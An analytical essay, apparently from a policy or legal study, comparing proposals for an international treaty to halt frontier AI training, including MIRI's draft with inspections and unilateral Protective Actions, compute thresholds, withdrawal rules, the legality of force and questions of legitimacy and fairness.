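The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if it had been better drafted. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and he was unwilling to open his country to inspection before the United States disarmed. The United States was equally unwilling to disarm first. An AI treaty would face the same problem, because the leading country would have to stop before it could be sure that the others had. If the treaty included punishments that no state could veto, the states it was meant to restrain would also have to agree to them.

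### How the AI proposals divide the work

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency and wanted it to help spread the benefits of AI while policing a few global red lines. States would still be responsible for enforcement. If the agency closely copied the nuclear system, serious violations would be referred to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

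*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing safety standards through trade instead of the Security Council. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. If a country let its developers ignore the agreed safety standards, the organisation would withdraw its certificate. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods made with the help of that country's AI, and could also stop selling it specialised chips. A carmaker that used local AI to design its cars might lose most of its foreign customers, which would give it a strong reason to complain to its government.

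Sanctions often fail because each state hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate, so a government that kept trading with the offender would risk exclusion too. Global aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies already judge countries in a similar way.

Trade exclusion would work best against a small country that depends on exports. It would be much harder to use against the United States, whose AI is part of so many products that a ban would hurt the countries imposing it. The scheme also excludes military and intelligence projects, reasonably, on the ground that states will agree on civilian rules sooner. A government could therefore continue a dangerous project by moving it into its defence ministry.

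*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also covers military projects. The draft treaty bans AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and requires regulation above 10²¹. Each state would enforce the ban at home and would have to prove through regular drills that it could halt a training run just before or just after the run crossed the limit, or cut off public access to a dangerous model. None of the other designs requires such drills. They would be useful even without a treaty, since few governments have ever practised stopping anything of this kind.

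Miotti's draft treaty has weaker provisions for when a state does not enforce the ban. Governments would report suspected cases to the Security Council, settle disputes by negotiation, and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. The ban covers possession and use, not only training, so it would outlaw models people already have on their own computers. The treaty would enter into force after only two states had ratified it.

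*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes building on the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, and examine models above it at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, development would have to pause. The paper's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations leave states responsible for making the developer stop. A government could therefore decline to enforce its own institute's finding.

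The home government also has some influence over the finding. The most revealing tests need access to a model's weights and sometimes a security clearance, so Scholefield and colleagues expect that each institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The other institutes would have to accept the results. The tests are also less conclusive than a treaty would need. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably cannot help someone make a weapon, but one that answers them well may not be able to help either. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of whether amateurs with access to the model get further than amateurs without it. The result could persuade a sceptical government, but the trial would take months.

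Scholefield and colleagues also describe a framework convention that Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024 through CIGI, a Canadian think tank. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols, as the UN climate convention does. Under their proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models whose risk was unacceptable until adequate safeguards existed. States might sign such a convention sooner because it requires little of them at first, but the power to stop a project would depend on protocols they might never finish.

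The ideas that reached the Security Council in 2026 were less detailed. Yoshua Bengio called for licences, but a treaty based on them would still need somebody to stop a developer that trained without a licence.

| Design | Finding | Decision | Execution | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's agency (2021) | Agency inspectors | The agency's governing body, then probably the Security Council | Member states | Limited, if it copies the IAEA |
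| Trager and colleagues (2023) | The certifying organisation, which examines each country's oversight | The same organisation, by granting or withdrawing certificates | Certified states, through trade bans | Possibly trade tribunals, if an excluded state sues |
| Miotti (2023) | Each state, and later an agency | Each state; suspected cases go to the Security Council | The host state | Negotiation between states |
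| CIGI's framework convention (2024) | Assessments of each model's risk | Left largely to protocols | Left largely to protocols | Left largely to protocols |
| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | National safety institutes | The institutes | The host state | No appeal body named |
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | The United States and China together for inspections; any one party for Protective Actions | The host state, or any other party by sabotage or force | The United States and China together, afterwards |

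### A treaty to halt the race to superintelligence

The last design in the table, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the only one that openly provides for attacks on AI projects. Scher and colleagues wrote out all fifteen articles of the treaty, with notes explaining their reasons. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to learn how to build it safely, which they think could be decades. They accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

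The treaty would let anyone carry out a training run below 10²² operations without approval. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that it used only methods from an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would more than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that existed when the treaty took effect. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, 10²² operations cost about $17,000 and 10²⁴ about $1.7 million.

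These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation. People could keep using existing models. The drafters see no way to recall weights that developers have already published.

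To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips at a declared site open to inspectors. They would still own the chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips from its members. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

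An Executive Council would run the system by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. A technical body under the Council would track chips and could order a pause if a declared training run produced worrying behaviour, but either country could veto the order.

### Who may inspect and who may attack

Under these rules, either government can prevent a declared training run of moderate size in the other's territory by withholding its inspector's signature. Hidden projects are harder to stop. Suppose Chinese intelligence officers believe that an American company has an undeclared cluster in Nevada. China can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. But Article X requires the Executive Council to approve the visit by consensus, and the voting rules in Article III do not require a member to stand aside when its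 own conduct is in question. The United States could therefore block the inspection by itself.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has the opposite default: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so the rule is untested, but it would still be better for an AI treaty than requiring the suspected state's consent.

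China would not need anyone's consent to attack the site in Nevada. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" that a state or company is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, may take Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing the government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but only "as soon as security permits", so a government that had sabotaged a project secretly could delay the statement for a long time.

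Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. But a party may skip those steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would include nearly any training run that could finish within days.

The definitions in Article II make an attack easier to justify, because unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A university that spent $2 million training a weather model might thus meet the legal description of a superintelligence project if the run exceeded the limits and the university had not obtained one of the exemptions for safe uses. Bombing the university would be disproportionate, but corrupting its files might seem proportionate to the attacker, who is the only judge of this before the attack.

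Afterwards the Executive Council reviews what happened. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions on the attacker or make it give up AI hardware. The attacker may have a vote here too. If China had sabotaged the Nevada site, it could apparently block a finding against itself and the United States could block one in China's favour, so the most likely outcome is no finding. The text requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word, so it isn't certain which voting rule would apply.

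One reasonable defence of letting one party act alone is that a government has a strong reason to admit inspectors if it knows its rival may attack when it refuses. But Article XII does not treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, though a rule that did would be easy to add. As the article is written, a suspicious government that cannot get an inspection must either do nothing or act on what its spies have told it. That intelligence could be wrong even if it seems credible, as American intelligence about Iraq probably did in 2003 to the people who relied on it.

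Most arms-control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spelled it out because they think the treaty would work largely through deterrence, and a state is more likely to be deterred if it knows what will happen when it violates the treaty. A leader who believes that superintelligence would be a great prize may need a plain warning. Written rules also let the treaty limit attacks that states might carry out anyway. This last argument is the strongest, because the conditions in Article XII are stricter than anything in MAIM.

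A companion version of the treaty is less lopsided. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article XII of this draft, on Protective Actions, has almost identical wording to the other version, but the institutions around it are different.

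| | Website draft | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may add others |
| Approving an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving a mid-sized training run | An international agency; no reply within 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
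| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | The United States and China receive everything |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Apparently consensus |
| Reviewing a Protective Action | The Council, which reports to a conference of all parties | The Council alone |

Under the website draft, eight of fifteen votes would be enough to send inspectors to Nevada, and neither the United States nor China could stop them. Neither country could block a finding that it had attacked without good reason. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react faster, and that power in the treaty should reflect where the world's frontier AI is. They are probably right that Washington and Beijing would rather sign a treaty they controlled, but such a treaty would restrain them least when one of them is suspected of breaking it.

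### The clock

The treaty's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days to explain itself, compared with 10 days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the Council has approved an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours.

Suppose a government has hidden a cluster of 10,000 H100s and starts an illegal training run on the day another country complains. Each chip achieves about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reaches the limit of 10²⁴ operations after 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

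| Step | Time since the complaint | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Host acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| Run passes the legal limit | 69 hours | 10²⁴ |
| Host gives its explanation | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Inspectors enter, if the Council approves the visit at once | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The host could meet every deadline and still finish a run twice the legal size. Scher and colleagues assume that developers will use less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chips work faster. On their figures, the cluster would cross the limit in only 1.2 days, before the host had to acknowledge the complaint.

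The accuser could save time by asking for an inspection immediately. Inspectors could then arrive with about a third of the run complete, provided that the accuser noticed the run on its first day, the Council agreed within the hour, and the host voted for an inspection of its own secret cluster.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the line the hidden cluster would cross in three days, would today be less capable than many that anyone can download. The cluster would have to run for about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, a scale that frontier developers have used. That is plenty of time for an inspection or several rounds of sanctions, so the procedure may well be fast enough to prevent a disaster, even though it is too slow to prevent a breach of the treaty.

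That margin would shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 10²⁶ achieve now, and the hidden cluster would again need only three days. The treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods, a measure its drafters say they dislike. The limit on further training is already a weak point, because a violator could download a capable model and improve it, and the cluster would reach the 10²³ limit in about seven hours.

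How long a violator has in practice depends on how well it can hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which would need about 15 megawatts, but that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach the limit. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 clusters of 10,000.

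### Leaving the treaty

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb. In the MIRI treaty, Scher and colleagues try to stop states from similarly withdrawing and then developing dangerous AI. Article XV lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Miotti's draft has a similar clause with six months' notice, but the MIRI treaty also requires a departing state to first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

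The United States seems very unlikely to dismantle its semiconductor industry because it had decided to leave a treaty. A government willing to withdraw would more likely refuse to do so, and the other members would have a year to decide whether to attack it.

The drafters mention some gentler alternatives that they leave out of the text. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, letting either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Factories could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. Countries could also put their most important data centres on neutral territory, where the host could confiscate them. Article VII already allows for hardware that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used.

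A switch that only suspended the chips would be much safer than a missile because it would kill nobody, and the owner could resume work if the accusation proved false. The main obstacle is that chips with controls that could resist tampering by a determined government do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing them would take two to five years from 2025. Each side would also worry that the other might use the switch during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

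### Whether a treaty can authorise force

The legal justification for Article XII is self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack. The treaty would therefore have to create a new right to use force, and a treaty's power to do that is limited.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other agreement. Those duties include the ban on force, so two states cannot cancel it through another agreement. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code of treaty law, goes further and voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. Lawyers generally agree that the ban on aggression is such a rule. Parties to the MIRI treaty would declare that a proper Protective Action is not aggression, but a court would not have to accept that declaration.

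The best answer to this objection is that force does not violate the ban if the host state agrees to it, and every party would have agreed to Protective Actions when it joined. African states made a similar bargain in the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity if the assembly of heads of state decides to. In December 2015 a smaller council of the union authorised a force for Burundi, but in January 2016 the assembly declined to send troops against the government's wishes.

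A treaty on Cyprus is closer to Article XII because it lets a single state decide. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution, and each reserved the right to "take action" alone if consultation failed, but only to restore the agreed order. Article XII sets a similar limit on the purpose of intervention. In July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, Turkey invaded and cited that right. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. The treaty's limit proved ineffective, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty allowed force at all.

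Consent given in advance is also weaker than consent given at the time of the action. A government under attack would surely object, and many lawyers would treat that as withdrawing its consent, though it is unsettled whether a government can withdraw consent in this way. The argument from consent is strongest for limited measures that the host has helped to set up, such as a remote switch, and weakest for a strike with missiles that the host is trying to shoot down.

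Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, so these powers would not bind a state that never joined. If a Gulf state refused to sign and let a company train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the treaty's members could refuse to sell it chips, subject to their trade agreements. But the treaty would not make it lawful for them to bomb the data centre. Even sabotage short of force would be hard to excuse as a countermeasure, because the Gulf state would not have broken any treaty commitment. A state that had withdrawn could make much the same argument.

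Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents. These show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives its powers to the Security Council, not to individual states. They say that precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

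The legal case would be stronger if nearly every country joined, because their agreement would be good evidence that states now read the Charter's rules on force differently. A peremptory rule can change only if the international community as a whole accepts a new one of the same rank. A coalition of 30 countries could not make that change, even if it included the United States and China.

A Security Council resolution would be a much firmer basis, because it could bind states that had not joined. If the United States and China had already agreed on a treaty, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. Scher and colleagues treat the Council mainly as a body to appeal to before attacking, but it would be more useful at the start, before anyone had been accused. The other members would probably insist on judging each case before anyone used force, which would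 bring back some of the delay that Article XII is meant to avoid.

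## Who ought to decide: consent, representation and the risk of abuse

A treaty or a Security Council resolution could make it lawful to stop a foreign AI project, but the people affected might still have good reason to reject the decision. Many governments think they have good reason to reject the veto, although they all signed the Charter that created it.

Suppose a company in Brazil is training a large model. American and Chinese intelligence agencies think the model may escape human control. Brazil's regulator has seen the same test results and thinks the training is safe. Brazil, its neighbours, the United States, China and an international agency could each claim the right to decide whether the training continues.

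### Four claims to the decision

Brazil would rely on consent, since the company works under Brazilian law and Brazil has never agreed that foreigners may stop it. Most international law starts from the consent of states, which here favours the host state. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), doubt that such consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which an institution may lack even if most people believe it has it. A dictatorship with no right to speak for its people cannot pass such a right on to an agency. Requiring every state to agree would also give every tyranny a veto.

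Weak states often have little choice about consenting. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Trade Organization, because staying out would do a small country too much harm. A country that signed an AI treaty to avoid losing its supply of chips would be in much the same position.

They presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, so Brazil's objection would carry weight. But Brazilian voters cannot consent on behalf of Argentines, whom the model might also harm. Elected governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners.

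Argentina could reply that everyone affected should have a say. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) suggests that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. That argument favours a universal body such as the UN General Assembly. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (Macdonald) separates two versions of the idea, one that gives affected people a share of power in an institution and a weaker one that asks those in power to consider their interests. Brazil could satisfy the weaker version immediately by telling its regulator to take Argentine lives into account.

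A share of power is much harder to arrange. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the world has no common political community to support a global democracy, and that a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. The General Assembly gives each state one vote, so states with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that people in different countries do not yet depend on one another enough to need a common legal order that greatly reduces state sovereignty. If an AI system really could kill everyone, that danger would be an obvious exception and would justify shared authority over frontier AI, though not over much else.

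The American and Chinese agencies might claim that they are better at preventing the harm. Lefkowitz accepts that an international institution can have some legitimacy because it works, even if it is not democratic. That reasoning favours an expert agency or, until one exists, the countries with the best intelligence and engineers. But nobody has a record of correctly predicting which training runs are dangerous, whereas the nuclear inspectors in Iraq turned out to be largely right.

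Erman and Furendal object, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), that judging AI governance only by its results overlooks procedure. If an agency stopped a dangerous AI project without letting Brazil speak, Brazil would have little reason to accept the agency's next decision. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Similarly, being able to stop a project does not by itself give an institution the right to stop it.

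The last claim is that a government must protect its own people. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that if the major powers believed their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they could warn other states that they would act in self-defence, and it accepts that they might have to use force. Relying on this duty favours countries with strong armed forces. It also cannot settle a dispute, because every government has the same duty. If the United States may bomb a data centre in Brazil to protect Americans, then Brazil may also bomb one in Texas to protect Brazilians, although it lacks the means to do so.

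The website answers that no government that understood the threat would want to build superintelligence. But it concedes that a leader who expected a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might take that risk. The self-defence claim therefore depends on whose estimate of the risk is right, and Brazil and the intelligence agencies disagree about that.

Since none of these claims is enough alone, Buchanan and Keohane combine parts of them. In their view, an institution should not persistently violate basic human rights, should achieve more than any workable alternative, and should follow its own procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to challenge its decisions and even whom it answers to. An institution that meets more of these conditions has a stronger claim, but it need not meet them all perfectly.

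In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane judge the Security Council legitimate but "highly flawed", and deny that it alone may authorise force. If it keeps failing to stop mass killings and cannot be reformed, they argue, other states may try to build a better institution, provided this is likely to work and unlikely to do serious harm. The argument is harder to make for AI, because the Council has not yet refused to stop a dangerous AI project and a rival body that looked like an American or Chinese tool might well make matters worse.

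### From a duty at home to a right abroad

Brazil may also have duties to people outside its borders. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine two bodies of law to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start with the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. States have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues treat it as a general principle of international law that therefore covers AI too. The principle is meant for disagreements like the one among experts over whether AI threatens humanity at all.

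Druzin and colleagues also draw on the right to life. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but it requires states to protect people from dangers created by private actors. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, and expects states to license and supervise such sites. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must do the same for AI. They add that a state can be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad, so Brazil would owe this duty to Argentines as well.

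The argument is plausible but goes further than the courts have. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only permits them to. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law, and the Human Rights Committee endorsed it only for environmental harm.

One of their cases also offers weaker support than it seems to. In 2022 the committee considered a complaint from Australia's Torres Strait Islanders about a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. It found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. The committee can therefore consider a complaint about a distant danger, but a government may win by showing that it has time to respond.

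Enforcement is even harder against the countries that matter most. China has never ratified the treaty that the committee monitors, and the United States has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints. Druzin and colleagues say that the right to life also binds states as customary law, but customary law does not itself provide a court to enforce that right.

Even if Brazil had a duty to regulate and broke it, other countries would not gain a right to attack the data centre. The International Court of Justice held in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, that states must try to prevent genocide beyond their borders, but only by lawful means. A duty to regulate AI could hardly permit them to use unlawful ones. If Brazil owed the duty to the world as a whole, other states could demand that it comply. The law is unsettled on whether states not injured by the breach may also take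 countermeasures.

In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain, as a precaution, from opening a plant at Sellafield to make nuclear fuel containing plutonium. The tribunal said that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to share information and work together on the risks, but it did not order Britain to keep the plant closed. Argentina could probably expect a similar ruling.

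A state can make more use of precaution in controlling its own market. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country could cite that ruling to defend a ban on goods made with the Brazilian model. Trager and colleagues propose such bans for states that do not regulate AI properly.

### What the nuclear bargain suggests about a two-power council

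A council run by the United States and China would ask other countries to obey rules they did not control. Most of them have already accepted an unequal bargain over nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states from its ban on acquiring such weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Brazil called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join for thirty years, until 1998.

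The treaty made two main promises in return. Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the fullest possible exchange of technology. Under Article VI, all members agreed to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm, but the treaty set no deadline.

The non-nuclear states did benefit from having neighbours without nuclear bombs. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The promise of access to nuclear technology has been kept less evenly. About thirty countries have nuclear power stations, but suppliers are reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium. India never joined the treaty and tested a bomb in 1974, yet the suppliers exempted it from their main restrictions in 2008. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for nuclear trade could reasonably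 feel cheated.

Disarmament has been the biggest disappointment. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

The non-nuclear states gave up their best bargaining tool in 1995, when members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent instead of extending it for a fixed period. In return, they received a promise of a treaty banning nuclear tests, which has never come into force. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later tried to enforce the disarmament promise in court. In 2016 the International Court of Justice split eight to eight over the case against Britain, and the president's casting vote dismissed it on procedural grounds.

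The draft by Scher and colleagues is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one way, because its ban on building superintelligence also binds the United States and China. It is less fair about who decides, because it gives those two countries a veto that no state has on the IAEA's Board. It would also preserve their lead. American and Chinese companies could keep using the powerful models they already had, while a Brazilian newcomer would need American and Chinese permission for a medium-sized training run.

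Other countries have complained for some time about being excluded from AI governance. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. That July the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their own AI. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

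These texts are mostly about access and representation, and neither proposes a power to halt frontier projects. If a two-power council offered other governments only inspections, many would see it as a way to keep them behind. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) similarly warns that control by powerful states and companies could entrench global hierarchies. A better bargain would include dates for sharing technology and admitting new members to the council. It should also expire unless the other countries renewed it, so that they did not repeat the mistake of 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely.

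### Objections and safeguards

A state might claim that a competitor's project is dangerous in order to delay it. Buchanan and Keohane worry that even democracies would disguise their interests in this way, perhaps without admitting it to themselves. Their earlier proposal, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), would discourage false claims. A state that wanted to attack would first have to show its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The attacker would face penalties if the review found the attack unjustified, and the states that had opposed action would face penalties if it found that the danger had been real. Money could go into escrow beforehand so that a powerful state could not refuse to pay.

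Requiring accusers to risk a deposit would work better for suspending a training run than for bombing, because money can make up for a few lost weeks but not for deaths. Suppose China had to deposit $2 billion to have a Brazilian training run suspended, and would lose it if the accusation proved false. China would expect to lose $0.2 billion if it was 90 per cent sure, and $1.4 billion if it was only 30 per cent sure. That should discourage weak accusations, but not if China thought that delaying a competitor was worth $5 billion. An independent body would therefore still have to check the evidence.

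Separating the body that finds the danger from the one that decides what to do can also reduce honest mistakes. Suppose two of twenty suspected projects are dangerous, and each body recognises 90 per cent of dangerous projects but wrongly condemns 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Who must agree to a stop | Dangerous projects stopped, on average | Safe projects stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 1.8 | 1.8 |
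| Two bodies that judge independently | 1.62 | 0.18 |

The second body prevents nine in ten mistaken stops but lets a few more dangerous projects through. That is a good trade if the usual danger is a costly cyberattack, but perhaps a bad one if the danger is extinction. Adding the second body works only if the two bodies have different evidence. If both rely on the same intelligence report, they will probably make the same mistake.

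A time limit could make this choice easier. One body could order a suspension of, say, two weeks, which would lapse unless the other body agreed to extend it. A court could then hear the developer and award compensation. The court would have to act quickly. The American order against Claude Fable 5 ended after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on it.

Inspectors could also become spies for a rival. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators, rather than an international agency, deal directly with companies. This should protect trade secrets, but a national regulator may be tempted to protect its country's leading company as well. Trager and colleagues also want technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI to be represented on the international board, to make the board harder for any group to misuse. More accountability may not help if it is to the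 wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, and so has had to act in their interests.

Some people fear that a ban on dangerous AI would require mass surveillance. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that cutting-edge AI needs so many chips and so much electricity that governments could monitor data centres and leave ordinary people alone. It warns that this may change in perhaps ten years if chips and training methods keep improving, so it proposes stopping that progress too. This proposal weakens the reassurance, because inspectors can count chips without bothering anyone, but to enforce a ban on research into better methods they would have to watch what scientists write and discuss. A narrower treaty could limit inspectors to large clusters and leave research alone, but it would become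 less effective over time.

The same page answers the broader fear of concentrated power by comparing AI with chemical weapons, which governments banned without becoming totalitarian. The ban would apply to governments as well as companies. This is a good defence of a simple ban, but a weaker one of an agency that can grant exceptions, because choosing who may train the best AI could make some countries and companies far more powerful than others. Such an agency would especially need a narrow mandate and published reasons for every exception.

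A host state could also set the terms of an intervention in advance. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that an elected government could invite named democracies to intervene if, for example, a coup overthrew it. A legitimate government could withdraw the invitation at any time. Nine votes in the Security Council could also cancel it, and no permanent member could veto that decision.

Brazil could sign a similar agreement in case criminals seized a data centre or Brazilian engineers lost control of a model. Outsiders would have clear permission to help, and Brazil would still be in charge of its own territory. The agreement would not help if Brazil itself refused to stop a dangerous project, because it could withdraw its consent.

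Stopping AI projects would also delay or prevent benefits, perhaps including new medicines. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of agreement about the risk of extinction. Other critics say precaution holds back economic growth and can serve as an excuse for protectionism.

Druzin and colleagues point out that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, supports precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He would still choose the least burdensome measure that works. By that test, a short suspension of one frontier training run is easy to defend, since it only postpones the benefits of AI. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, needs much stronger evidence of danger, because many people would die without seeing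 those benefits.

The most practical objection to a global system is that it will not work. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, calls control by a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. It argues that no major power will hold back its own AI while its adversaries advance theirs. It adds that trying to prevent one catastrophe could cause another, such as a war. R Street prefers constant communication between governments, informal rules and ethical standards set by professional bodies, and wants the United States to keep up with its adversaries in the meantime.

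R Street has been right so far about how governments behave. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop a frontier project at the other's request. But states have restrained themselves before when they feared a weapon more than they wanted it, and R Street accepts that treaties can help against malicious uses of AI. An agreement that covered chips would also be easier to enforce than a promise about software alone, because the supply of chips is concentrated. R Street's own approach relies on companies and governments to volunteer information, which is an obvious weakness. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. And if every country follows the advice to keep up with its adversaries, the race that makes agreement difficult will continue.

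### What the public says

Surveys show wide support for controlling AI but are less helpful on who should control it. In 2018 the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had the polling company YouGov ask 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's best interests. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, and about half of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each. Those answers are now old, and trusting an organisation to build AI is not the same as trusting it to stop someone else's project.

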